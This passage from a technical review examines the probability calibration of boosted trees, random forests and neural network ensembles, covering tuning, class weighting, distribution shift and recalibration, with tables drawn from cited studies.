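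Futami and Nitanda's experiments are more informative. They trained this variant on 200 points from two overlapping classes with two features. More rounds steadily lowered the calibration error on the training data, but not necessarily on the test data. When they increased the number of training points $n$, and the number of rounds in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, the test calibration error fell steadily. One-split trees, which are too shallow for the theorem, behaved much like trees of depth 3. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, trees of depth 3 also behaved much like trees of depth 30.

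They found a similar pattern for two-layer neural networks. On the breast cancer data, longer training reduced the training calibration error of networks with 10 and with 100 hidden units, with no corresponding improvement in test error. A deep network can also adjust its predictions to match average outcomes on its training rows, as Błasiok and colleagues pointed out. Good calibration on the training data therefore can't by itself explain why trees would be better calibrated than networks. For both, calibration on new rows depends on how much of the training calibration carries over.

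### Deep trees and too many rounds

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana ran the clearest test of tree size, boosting both one-split trees and full trees on log loss. Full trees had higher cross-entropy than one-split trees on six of their eight problems. When they used AdaBoost with Platt scaling instead, full trees had lower cross-entropy on five of the eight. The table shows test-set cross-entropy for five of the problems.

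| Problem | Log loss, one-split | Log loss, full trees | AdaBoost + Platt, one-split | AdaBoost + Platt, full trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.671 | 0.511 |
| Crops in aerial images | 0.341 | 0.478 | 0.335 | 0.243 |
| Particle physics | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.830 | 0.789 |
| Medical (MEDIS) | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.383 | 0.388 |
| Letters A–M or N–Z | 0.579 | 0.346 | 0.544 | 0.145 |

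On the crop images, full trees were much better than one-split trees after Platt scaling but much worse under log-loss boosting. Full trees can evidently separate these classes well, so their high loss probably comes from bad probabilities. This is strong evidence that larger trees can harm calibration. But these trees were fully grown, without XGBoost's penalty on leaf values or minimum child weight, so the results don't show how much extra depth harms calibration in XGBoost.

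There is similar experimental evidence that the number of rounds affects calibration. In simulations by Mease and colleagues, LogitBoost's probabilities became too extreme with more rounds, and Futami and Nitanda also varied the number of rounds with other settings fixed. The training loss kept falling in both cases, so it didn't reveal the problem.

How many trees is too many depends on their depth and the learning rate. In the worked leaf, 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 would move the logit about as far as 100 rounds at 0.1. Early stopping is therefore more useful than a fixed number of rounds.

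### Class weights and resampling

If only 1% of cases are positive, many users give the positive rows extra weight or remove some of the negative ones. This changes the probabilities that minimise the loss. With a weight of $r$ on positive rows, the best prediction for an input with a true probability of $p$ is

$$q = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}.$$

The XGBoost documentation suggests the ratio of negative to positive rows as a typical value for its class weight, which would be 99 here. The effect is large:

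| True probability | Best prediction with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

This error would remain with unlimited data, so it doesn't come from overfitting. Keeping only one in 99 negative rows causes the same error. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* advise users to rebalance the classes only if they care about ranking, and not if they need the right probabilities. The formula supports this advice, though it isn't an experimental result.

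In theory, the weight adds $\ln r$ to every logit, which is 4.6 for a weight of 99. Subtracting this may not be enough in practice, because the weights also multiply the gradients and curvatures. In the leaf of 20 positive rows at a probability of 0.99, a weight of 99 changes $G$ from −0.2 to −19.8 and $H$ from 0.198 to 19.6. The leaf value rises from 0.167 to 0.96, so the penalty barely restrains it. The minimum child weight wouldn't prevent such a leaf until the probability passed 0.9995. Platt scaling on held-out rows with the original class frequencies can correct for both the weights and some of this extra overconfidence.

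Leaving rare classes unweighted creates a different problem. By default, XGBoost requires the curvature of the rows in each leaf to total at least 1. If boosting starts from a probability of 1% for every row, each row has a curvature of only 0.0099, so a leaf needs at least 102 rows. The first tree therefore can't isolate a smaller group, even if every row in it is positive.

Larger groups can get too large a correction. Suppose 60 of a leaf's 120 rows are positive. The leaf's gradient is −58.8 and its curvature is 1.19, which gives a leaf value of 26.9. With a learning rate of 0.3, the probability jumps from 0.01 to 0.97 in one round, although the frequency in the leaf is 0.5. Later trees can correct this, but training may be unstable. For this reason, XGBoost's notes suggest limiting the leaf value to 1 in heavily imbalanced problems, so that the logit would rise by at most 0.3 per round.

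### Tuning and small samples

Choosing the depth and number of rounds by accuracy or ROC-AUC does not prevent inflated logits, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant changes neither measure. The evidence that tuning this way makes boosted trees overconfident is indirect, because neither Berta and colleagues' stopping experiments with XGBoost nor the *Real-TabPFN* comparison of CatBoost models isolates the tuning measure as the cause of miscalibration.

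Small samples increase the risk of overconfidence because a few unusual labels can dominate a leaf. Futami and Nitanda's experiment supports this directly, although only for simulated data and their own variant of boosting. A small validation set also makes early stopping less reliable, since a round may have the lowest loss by chance.

But a model that stops boosting too soon is underconfident, because boosting usually starts from a single prediction for all rows and moves predictions away from it over successive rounds. For example, if 90% of the rows in a large group are positive and boosting starts from a probability of 0.5, the group's prediction after 10 rounds is only 0.76 with a learning rate of 0.1 and a negligible penalty. The logit would have to be almost twice as large to match the true frequency.

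This could explain the calibration slope of 2.41 for XGBoost in the study of drug-resistant infections, where the logits were less than half as large as they should have been. Strong penalties, a high minimum child weight or a low learning rate with too few trees would all shrink the logits. The study didn't vary these settings, so the cause remains unknown. Boosted trees tend to overfit, but adding more regularisation in a case like this would make the probabilities worse.

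## Why do random forests tend towards underconfidence?

A random forest can be underconfident however many trees it has, because it averages its trees' predictions. A boosted model adds its trees' predictions together, so although it is underconfident if it stops too early, further rounds correct the error.

Each tree in a forest trains on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing rows at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the training set. On average, the sample includes about 63% of the distinct training rows. At each split, the tree considers only a random subset of the features. To estimate the probability of class 1, the forest can have each tree vote for the majority class in the leaf that a case reaches and use the share of votes for class 1, or it can average the frequencies of class 1 in those leaves. If the trees grow until every leaf contains only one class, both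 methods give the same probability.

### Errors that can go only one way

Suppose a case has a true probability of 0. Nine of ten trees correctly predict 0, but the tenth, grown on an unlucky sample, predicts 1. The forest then predicts 0.1. No other tree can cancel the error, because no tree can predict less than 0. Adding more trees doesn't help. If each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, a forest of 1,000 trees will also predict about 0.1. Similarly, a case with a true probability of 1 would get about 0.9. Near the middle of the scale, errors can go both ways and largely cancel.

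Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana gave this explanation for their results in 2005. Forests were well calibrated on three of their eight problems and showed a milder form of boosted trees' S-shaped curve on the other five. The curve was clearest on the two letter-recognition tasks, and calibration was worst on the one that separates the letters A–M from N–Z. Few cases in that task are ambiguous, so most true probabilities are probably near 0 or 1, where errors pull predictions toward the middle. Forests were well calibrated on the particle-physics problem, where the classes overlap heavily.

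Bagged trees, which consider every feature at each split, were less underconfident. The random choice of features makes the trees in a forest vary more, so it is more likely that some of them will get an easy case wrong.

### Overconfident trees in an underconfident forest

A single fully grown tree has the opposite problem, overconfidence. Each of its leaves contains only one class, so it assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. If it is right 85% of the time, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high. Averaging many such trees lowers the confidence by an amount that depends on how often their predictions differ.

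Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula for this effect. They were studying neural networks, but the algebra holds for any average of two-class probabilities. They measure overconfidence by

$$D(f) = \mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] - \mathbb{E}[f(1-f)],$$

which is the Brier score minus the value it would have if the predictions were calibrated. $D$ is positive if the predictions are too extreme overall and negative if they are too close to 0.5. For the average $\bar f$ of $K$ models,

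$$D(\bar f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D(f_k) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathbb{E}[(f_j-f_k)^2].$$

The last term is the average squared difference between the predictions of two models. Averaging therefore lowers $D$ unless all the models agree.

For fully grown trees, which predict only 0 or 1, $D$ is simply the error rate. The squared difference between two trees is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. A large forest of such trees therefore has

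$$D(\text{forest}) \approx \text{error rate of one tree} - \text{disagreement rate of two trees}.$$

In the example above, each tree is wrong 10% of the time, and two independent trees disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. $D$ is −0.08, so the forest is underconfident.

Noisy labels can instead make a random forest overconfident. Suppose there is only one feature and the labels are coin flips. A fully grown tree then gives a new case the label of the nearest row in its bootstrap sample. The nearest row in the whole training set is in about 63% of these samples, so at least that share of the trees predict its label. The forest's average confidence is about 82%, although it is right only half the time. Two trees disagree on only about 27% of cases, even though each is wrong on 50%.

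In *Random forest calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) saw this kind of overconfidence in simulated data with known probabilities. When two classes overlapped heavily and there were few features, forests with default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme. With more features, the trees became more varied and the overconfidence decreased.

### Forests that fit their training data almost perfectly

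*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) simulated 192 scenarios with 1,000 training sets each. The training sets had 200 or 4,000 rows, and the minimum leaf size was 2 or 20. In most scenarios the median ROC-AUC on the training data was at least 0.97, which would normally suggest severe overfitting. But on new data, the median ROC-AUC was typically only 0.025 below that of the true model. The forests had learned narrow peaks of high probability around single positive rows. These peaks probably do little harm, because few new cases fall inside them.

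On the training data, the forests were always underconfident. About 63% of the trees were trained on any given positive row and give it a probability close to 1. If the other trees give it 0.3 on average, the forest predicts 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.74. A similar negative row gets 0.63 × 0 + 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.11. The forest separates the two rows easily, but its predictions are less extreme than the correct values on the training data, which would be 1 and 0.

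This underconfidence poorly predicted calibration on new data, where the median calibration slope ranged from 0.45 (overconfident) to 2.34 (underconfident) across scenarios. Slopes were mainly higher when the classes were easier to separate, as expected if one-sided errors near 0 and 1 cause the underconfidence. They were also higher with larger leaves, which make the single trees less overconfident, so averaging them is more likely to make the forest underconfident.

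In cases where forests trained on 200 rows had a calibration slope above 1, which indicates underconfidence, forests trained on 4,000 rows had an even higher slope. A forest never fits its averaged probability to the labels, so nothing in training corrects the underconfidence.

Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees when the goal is to estimate probabilities. When they tuned the minimum leaf size by log loss on three medical datasets, the best values were 8, 261 and 591 rows, far above the defaults in many software packages.

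### Tuning and recalibrating a forest

Tree depth had the largest effect on calibration in Shaker and Hüllermeier's simulations. In one example with two features, a maximum depth of 4 gave better probabilities than 2 or 8. Shallow trees put cases with different true probabilities in the same leaf, while deep trees estimate frequencies from very few rows. Increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50 to 500 also helped by reducing random variation between forests.

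They then tested forests on 30 real two-class datasets with 130 to 14,980 rows. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Forest | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees, default settings | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| 500 trees | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| 100 trees, tuned | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| With beta calibration | 0.093 | 0.424 | 0.092 |
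| With Venn-Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |

No correction improved every measure. Venn-Abers had the lowest ECE but one of the highest Brier scores. Isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1, which probably explains its very high log loss. The tuned forest was in the statistically best group on accuracy and on all three measures in the table. Its average Brier score is worse than the default forest's only because of one dataset of brain recordings, on which the tuned forest scored 0.200 and the default forest 0.068. The ECE figures are weak evidence because 27 of the 30 datasets had fewer than 500 rows in each test set.

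A forest can be recalibrated using out-of-bag predictions instead of a separate held-out set. For each row, these predictions average only the trees that did not train on it. Isotonic regression and beta calibration did better on all four measures with out-of-bag predictions than with a separate calibration set.

### Smoothed leaves and votes

Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary row of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with three positive rows predicts 4/5 instead of 1. This makes a single tree less overconfident, but in a forest it pulls the average further towards 0.5. Boström (2007) found that forests without smoothing had clearly better accuracy, ROC-AUC and Brier scores on 34 datasets.

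Shaker and Hüllermeier also found that smoothing tended to harm accuracy and the Brier score but generally improved log loss. This is probably because a forest gives a class a probability of exactly 0 if all its trees do, and the log loss is infinite if that class turns out to be the true one. Smoothing prevents zero probabilities, and larger forests produce them less often, which would also explain why going from 100 to 500 trees lowered log loss but not ECE.

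Voting has the opposite effect to smoothing, because a leaf with eight positive rows out of ten counts as a full vote for class 1. Boström (2008), in *Calibrating Random Forests*, builds on the finding that voting forests have a lower squared error than forests that average leaf frequencies. The method it introduces keeps the averaged frequencies but moves part of the probability to the most likely class. With two classes, a confidence of $p$ becomes

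$$r + (1-r)\,p,$$

where $r$ is between 0 and 1 and comes from calibration data. This can raise confidence but never lower it, so it helps only if the forest is underconfident.

Vote shares can also be far too extreme. Suppose a region contains 100 training rows, 60 of them positive, and every tree treats it as one leaf. About 97% of bootstrap samples will have a positive majority there, so the forest predicts 0.97, whereas averaging the leaf frequencies would give 0.6. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) describes a simulated forest that classified as accurately as possible but had "catastrophically poor" probabilities.

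### Adding logits and averaging probabilities

A random forest averages its trees' probabilities, so it can't be more confident than its most confident tree. If each of ten trees gives class 1 a probability of 0.62, equivalent to a logit of 0.5, the forest also predicts 0.62. A boosted model in which each of ten trees adds 0.5 to the logit reaches a logit of 5, or a probability of 0.993. With 100 such trees, the boosted model's logit rises to 50, while the forest still predicts 0.62 because extra trees only make its average more stable.

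Neither design guarantees good calibration. Shaker and Hüllermeier compared tuned versions of several models on the same 30 datasets:

| Model | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| XGBoost | 0.087 | 0.281 | 0.089 |
| Neural network | 0.112 | 0.399 | 0.077 |
| Single decision tree | 0.110 | 1.084 | 0.076 |

XGBoost had the lowest log loss but the highest ECE of the four models, and the neural network was in the statistically best group on ECE. This is some evidence against both models' reputations, but the test sets were small. The single tree had the lowest ECE even though its log loss was worse than the 0.69 that a model gets by always predicting 0.5, so these ECE figures don't reflect some serious errors.

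### Averaging neural networks

Averaging the predictions of several neural networks lowers their confidence in the same way. Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, because each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class.

If the members of an ensemble are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, but it can't be more confident than they are on average, so it is usually underconfident overall. Wu and Gales found this underconfidence on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of three kinds of network.

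Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets on CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

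Averaging lowered the ECE of the overconfident networks but multiplied that of the well-calibrated ones by six. Even the average of the overconfident networks must have been underconfident on some images, because overconfidence throughout would have required an average confidence of 84.3%, and its members' confidence averaged at most 80.6%.

Most of the effect of averaging comes from the first few networks. In an experiment with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and mixup, which tends to make even single networks underconfident, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of fifteen.

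Recalibration should therefore come after averaging. Temperature scaling after averaging lowered the ECE of the fifteen-network ensemble to 3.2%. Tanna and colleagues scaled their tabular foundation models before averaging them, which may explain their ensemble's relatively high ECE.

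## What happens to calibration when the data shift?

Most of the corrections and comparisons so far, including temperature scaling an ensemble, rely on held-out data from the same source as the test data. In practice, a model may be used on patients from a later year or another hospital, or on images from a different camera. Such differences between the training data and the data the model is used on are called distribution shift. Both boosted trees and neural networks usually become less well calibrated under shift, but very few studies have compared the two on shifted tabular data.

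### Three kinds of shift

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same:

- Covariate shift changes how common each kind of input is, but not the probability of the outcome for a given input. A hospital might start to see older patients while the risk at each age stays the same.
- Prior probability shift, or label shift, changes how common each class is, but not what the inputs in each class look like. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same.
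- Concept shift changes the probability of the outcome for a given input, as when a new treatment halves the death rate.

Calibration can fail under covariate shift even though no individual's risk has changed. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for two equally large groups whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. The average rate is 0.8, so the model is calibrated. If the mix changes to 20% from the first group and 80% from the second, the true rate becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74, and the prediction is six percentage points too high. A model that predicted 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 for the second would stay calibrated with any mix. A model that is calibrated within each of several groups stays calibrated if only the sizes of the groups change. Multicalibration requires calibration within groups, so it gives some protection against covariate shift.

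Label shift has a simple effect on the correct probabilities. If the overall frequency of class 1 changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct logit of every input changes by the same amount:

$$\ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If the frequency of the positive class rises from 10% to 20%, every logit should rise by 0.81, so a prediction of 0.5 should become 0.69. Without this change, even a model that learned the training data well will give probabilities that are too low. Its ROC-AUC stays the same, because the distribution of scores within each class doesn't change.

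Concept shift can make any kind of model miscalibrated. For example, patients of a certain type might die 20% of the time in one possible future and, because of a new treatment, 10% of the time in another, with exactly the same inputs in both. A model trained before the change gives the same predictions in both futures, so it can be calibrated in at most one of them. It can anticipate the change only if the training data already contain signs of it, such as a steady decline in deaths.

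EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over this period while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so by the end the formula predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Because outcomes improved even though the recorded risk factors got worse, the relation between them must have changed.

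### Shifted images

Much of the early evidence on calibration under shift comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the distortions. Dropout here means switching off random parts of the network at prediction time and averaging many predictions.

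| Data | ECE | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the images became more distorted. Temperature scaling helped, but it left a large calibration error under strong distortion because the temperature was fitted on undistorted images. If those images need a temperature of 1.5 and badly blurred ones need 3, dividing the logits by 1.5 corrects only part of the overconfidence on the blurred images. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and about five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help,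 so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come from having more parameters.

These networks were overconfident to begin with. Hekler and colleagues found that calibration improved under shift in the newer networks that are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested all their models on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs that other researchers collected later using ImageNet's original procedure. The older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037. On artificially corrupted images, the newer networks' ECE kept falling as the corruption got worse, even though their accuracy fell too.

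### Robustness or two errors cancelling?

Hekler and colleagues say calibration improves because shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, so it is underconfident by nine points. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 70% but its confidence only to 67%, the gap shrinks to three points, but only because confidence fell less than it should have.

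If this is right, correcting the underconfidence beforehand should make calibration worse under strong shift. In the example, temperature scaling would raise the confidence on clean images by nine points. If it raised the confidence on corrupted images by the same amount, to 76%, the network would be overconfident on them by six points, twice the original error. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in EVA, where temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

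Some of the newer networks' advantage seems to be real robustness. Their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the older networks' did. They also had a lower ECE after recalibration on clean images, even under severe shift. Separating the two effects requires the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

One of the tests, ImageNet-A, was also unfair to the older networks. Its makers chose its 7,500 photographs because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The older networks in the comparison included a ResNet-50, whose confidence was bound to look too high on photographs chosen this way.

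The newer networks' unusual behaviour did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images in 15 ways. ECE rose along with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, though ConvNeXt still had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE. Hekler and colleagues attribute the robustness on ImageNet to training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, rather than the architecture.

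Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new medical scanners or photographs from other places. Several of their results also look like errors cancelling out. For example, without recalibration, networks trained with label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but they often had a higher ECE than other networks on unshifted data.

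In ensembles, temperature scaling after averaging usually gave the lower ECE on unshifted data, as Rahaman and Thiery had found, but scaling each network before averaging gave the lower ECE on shifted data. Averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident, which would offset the overconfidence that shift causes. The better order therefore depends on whether one expects the data to shift.

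Fine-tuning networks pretrained on large image collections improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data. Cancelling errors can't easily explain an improvement on both. A separate test showed that the benefit came from the pretraining, not from the networks' larger size.

### Shifted tables

Most studies of tabular data under distribution shift leave out calibration. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares boosted trees, tabular networks and methods designed to withstand shift. Helli and colleagues summarise its main result as showing that those methods did not consistently outperform boosted trees. They also report that in WhyShift, another benchmark, boosted trees outperformed other models on shifted data but still did worse than on unshifted data. These results concern classification performance, not calibration.

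Work on tabular foundation models has the same gap. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks. ROC-AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, depending on the task, but the study did not measure calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug measured calibration in their ranking of 21 classifiers, but only on data without shift.

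Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration on shifted tabular data, using 37 million records of whether people clicked on online advertisements. They trained an MLP and then replaced a growing share of the categorical values in the test data with random ones. Across the levels of replacement, the median ECE was 0.097 for a single network, 0.100 for an ensemble and 0.085 with dropout. Temperature scaling raised the single network's median ECE to 0.113. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the original data, because scaling would then raise its confidence before the shift made it overconfident, as with EVA.

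The log losses differed much more than the ECEs, at 0.79 for the single network and 0.55 for the ensemble. About 25% of the records were clicks, so always predicting 25% would give a log loss of 0.56. At a typical level of shift, the single network was therefore much worse than a constant prediction. The study did not include boosted trees, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better.

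### Trees and networks on later data

Helli and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of boosted trees and networks, on ten small real datasets that change over time. They trained each model on the earlier periods, then tested it on held-out rows from those periods and on rows from later ones. The table shows the average ECE of models that did not receive the period as a feature. The network in the last row averages its weights over the course of training, a technique meant to improve performance on new data.

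| Model | ECE, same periods | ECE, later periods |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| LightGBM | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost | 0.138 | 0.153 |
| CatBoost | 0.125 | 0.172 |
| Network with averaged weights | 0.150 | 0.232 |

Every model was worse calibrated on the later periods. The boosted trees were better calibrated than the network trained from scratch, whose ECE rose the most, but worse than TabPFN. A plain network without weight averaging had almost the same ECE on later data as the network trained from scratch, 0.233. Helli and colleagues suggest that these two networks did badly because they had little training data, so the comparison may not apply to larger tables. They also chose the settings of the boosted trees and the two networks by ROC-AUC, which does not measure calibration.

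For XGBoost and LightGBM, the increase is within the uncertainty of the averages. But the table probably understates the effect of shift. The test sets from the same periods held 3 to 8% of each dataset's rows, and those from later periods held 20 to 70%, so more of the error in the first column is likely to be noise.

Training only on the most recent period to limit the effect of shift leaves fewer rows. Training this way raised CatBoost's ECE on later data from 0.172 to 0.221 and the plain network's from 0.233 to 0.355, but barely changed XGBoost's.

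Helli and colleagues' own model is a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic tables whose underlying processes change over time. It can use a trend in the training data to anticipate later changes, and it becomes less certain about periods further in the future. Its ECE on the later periods was 0.062, compared with 0.083 for ordinary TabPFN when both received the period as a feature. The model's ECE was higher, at 0.103, on the same periods as the training data. As with the newer image networks, the lower ECE under shift may mean that the shift offset some underconfidence, although the small test sets could also explain part of the difference.

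### A change in the event rate

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, compared three foundation models with several kinds of regression and with LightGBM after Platt scaling. In two of the tests on real patients, the event rate changed greatly. In the first, the models were trained to predict death or dependency after a stroke using British patients, 80% of whom had this outcome, and tested on patients in other countries, where the rate was 55%. In the second, they predicted death from sepsis in groups with death rates of 4.9% and 19%.

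Every model misestimated the overall level of risk by a large amount, whether it had 200 training patients or 3,000. The median correction needed on the logit scale was between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between 1.2 and 1.5 for sepsis. The label-shift formula gives −1.19 and 1.52, so the change in the event rate is enough to explain errors of about this size. A concept shift that multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor would look the same. Platt scaling did not prevent the error in LightGBM, because the scaling was fitted to patients from the original population.

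The differences between models were small by comparison, so choosing a different model would have done little to solve the problem. Ebrahim measured the average distance between the predicted risks and a smooth curve through the observed outcomes, which is similar to ECE without bins. In the stroke test, this error was between 0.20 and 0.22 for the foundation models and a penalised logistic regression. Across the two tests, TabPFN's error was 0.002 to 0.006 larger than the regression's, and the error of TabICLv2, another foundation model, was 0.009 to 0.024 larger.

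TabPFN did have an advantage in small samples when the event rate changed less. For death within 14 days of a stroke, its error was 0.024 lower than the regression's with 200 training patients, but only 0.0005 lower with 3,000. In a third dataset, of injured patients from hospitals not in the training data, every model was still overconfident with 3,000 training patients, with median calibration slopes between 0.70 and 0.85.

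### Later patients and other hospitals

Other clinical studies also suggest that the calibration of trees and networks can drift in the same direction. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They trained several kinds of model, including logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, on patients from 2003 and tested them on patients up to 2012. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their ROC-AUC stayed near 0.75. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period. If label shift were the only cause, patients with a predicted risk of 20% would have had an actual risk of about 16.5% by 2012.

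The literature review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reports a study of hospital readmission in which the models differed more. On later patients, logistic regression had calibration slopes close to 1, while boosted trees and random forests were slightly overconfident, with slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Deep networks underestimated the risk for the patients at highest risk. A slope of 0.88 is a small error, since a prediction of 90% should have been about 87%.

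Studies of single models show how much the effect of a new setting can vary:

- In *Development and internal temporal validation of an explainable XGBoost model*, which predicts pregnancy after the transfer of a frozen embryo, XGBoost had a slope of 0.965 on later patients and logistic regression 0.931. Both were still well calibrated.
- In *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients*, XGBoost had a slope of 1.013 on internal test data and 0.889 on external data. Its intercept fell from −0.04 to −0.48, so a prediction of 50% should have been about 38% in the external group.
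- In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, a random forest had a slope of 0.304 at another centre. Only 61% as many events occurred as it predicted, although its ROC-AUC was close to 0.90.

The thyroid result shows that a random forest's tendency towards underconfidence doesn't reliably protect it when the data shift. None of these three studies reports how a neural network's calibration changed in the same setting, so they can't show whether trees or networks are more robust. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) cites a review that found that machine learning studies of kidney injury seldom reported calibration.

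### Recalibration with and without new labels

Recalibration on the original population can't correct for a shift that happens later. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for one model that classifies satellite images, temperature scaling on clear images left ECE on cloudy images essentially unchanged (0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after).

Labelled data from the new population are much more useful. Ebrahim refitted the slope and offset of each foundation model and of the penalised regression on 500 local patients. The average error fell from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023 in the stroke test, and from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033 in the sepsis test. Refitting on 100 patients helped less. With a true event rate of 19%, the rate observed in 100 patients has a standard error of about four percentage points, compared with less than two points for 500.

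Recalibration can also do harm when the data have not shifted. In Ebrahim's simulations, where the true risks were known, recalibrating TabPFN or the penalised regression on 500 patients from the original population raised the error by 0.004 to 0.011 when the model had already been trained on 3,000 patients. The correction added more error through noise than it removed.

One can correct for label shift without new labels. If the new class frequencies are known, the formula gives the amount to add to each logit. If they are unknown, an iterative method can estimate them. It adjusts the predictions to a guess at the frequencies, takes the average of the adjusted predictions as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The method assumes the model was calibrated on the original data and the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before.

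Because this method uses only the predicted probabilities, it works with trees as well as networks. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) tested a related correction on coloured images of digits and found qualitatively similar results with boosted trees and a deep network. Corrections for label shift may often be useful on tabular data, since *AdapTable* (2024) found that class frequencies had changed in all five shifted datasets it examined, and that the networks' predictions were still biased towards the old frequencies.

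Temperature scaling and Platt scaling also adjust all inputs with the same prediction in the same way. In the example with two groups, fitting them to labelled data from the new mix would change 0.8 to 0.74. The model would be calibrated again, but only until the mix changed. A correction that also uses the features could learn to predict 0.9 for one group and 0.7 for the other. *Field-aware Calibration* (2019) does this with a small additional neural network. On the Avazu advertising data, its method had the lowest calibration error within groups of similar records of all the methods compared.

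## What do the models predict far from their training data?

Patients from another hospital usually resemble the training patients, but some inputs are much further from the training data, such as a blood pressure of 120 mistyped as 1,200, or a newborn's record given to a model trained on adults. On such inputs, a standard neural network usually becomes almost certain of its answer. A tree model repeats the prediction it makes at the edge of the training data, so its confidence stops growing there. Both can be badly overconfident.

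### Why a network's confidence tends to 1

The usual nonlinear function in a neural network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As long as a change in the input doesn't switch any unit on or off, the network acts as a linear function plus an offset. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function and offset.

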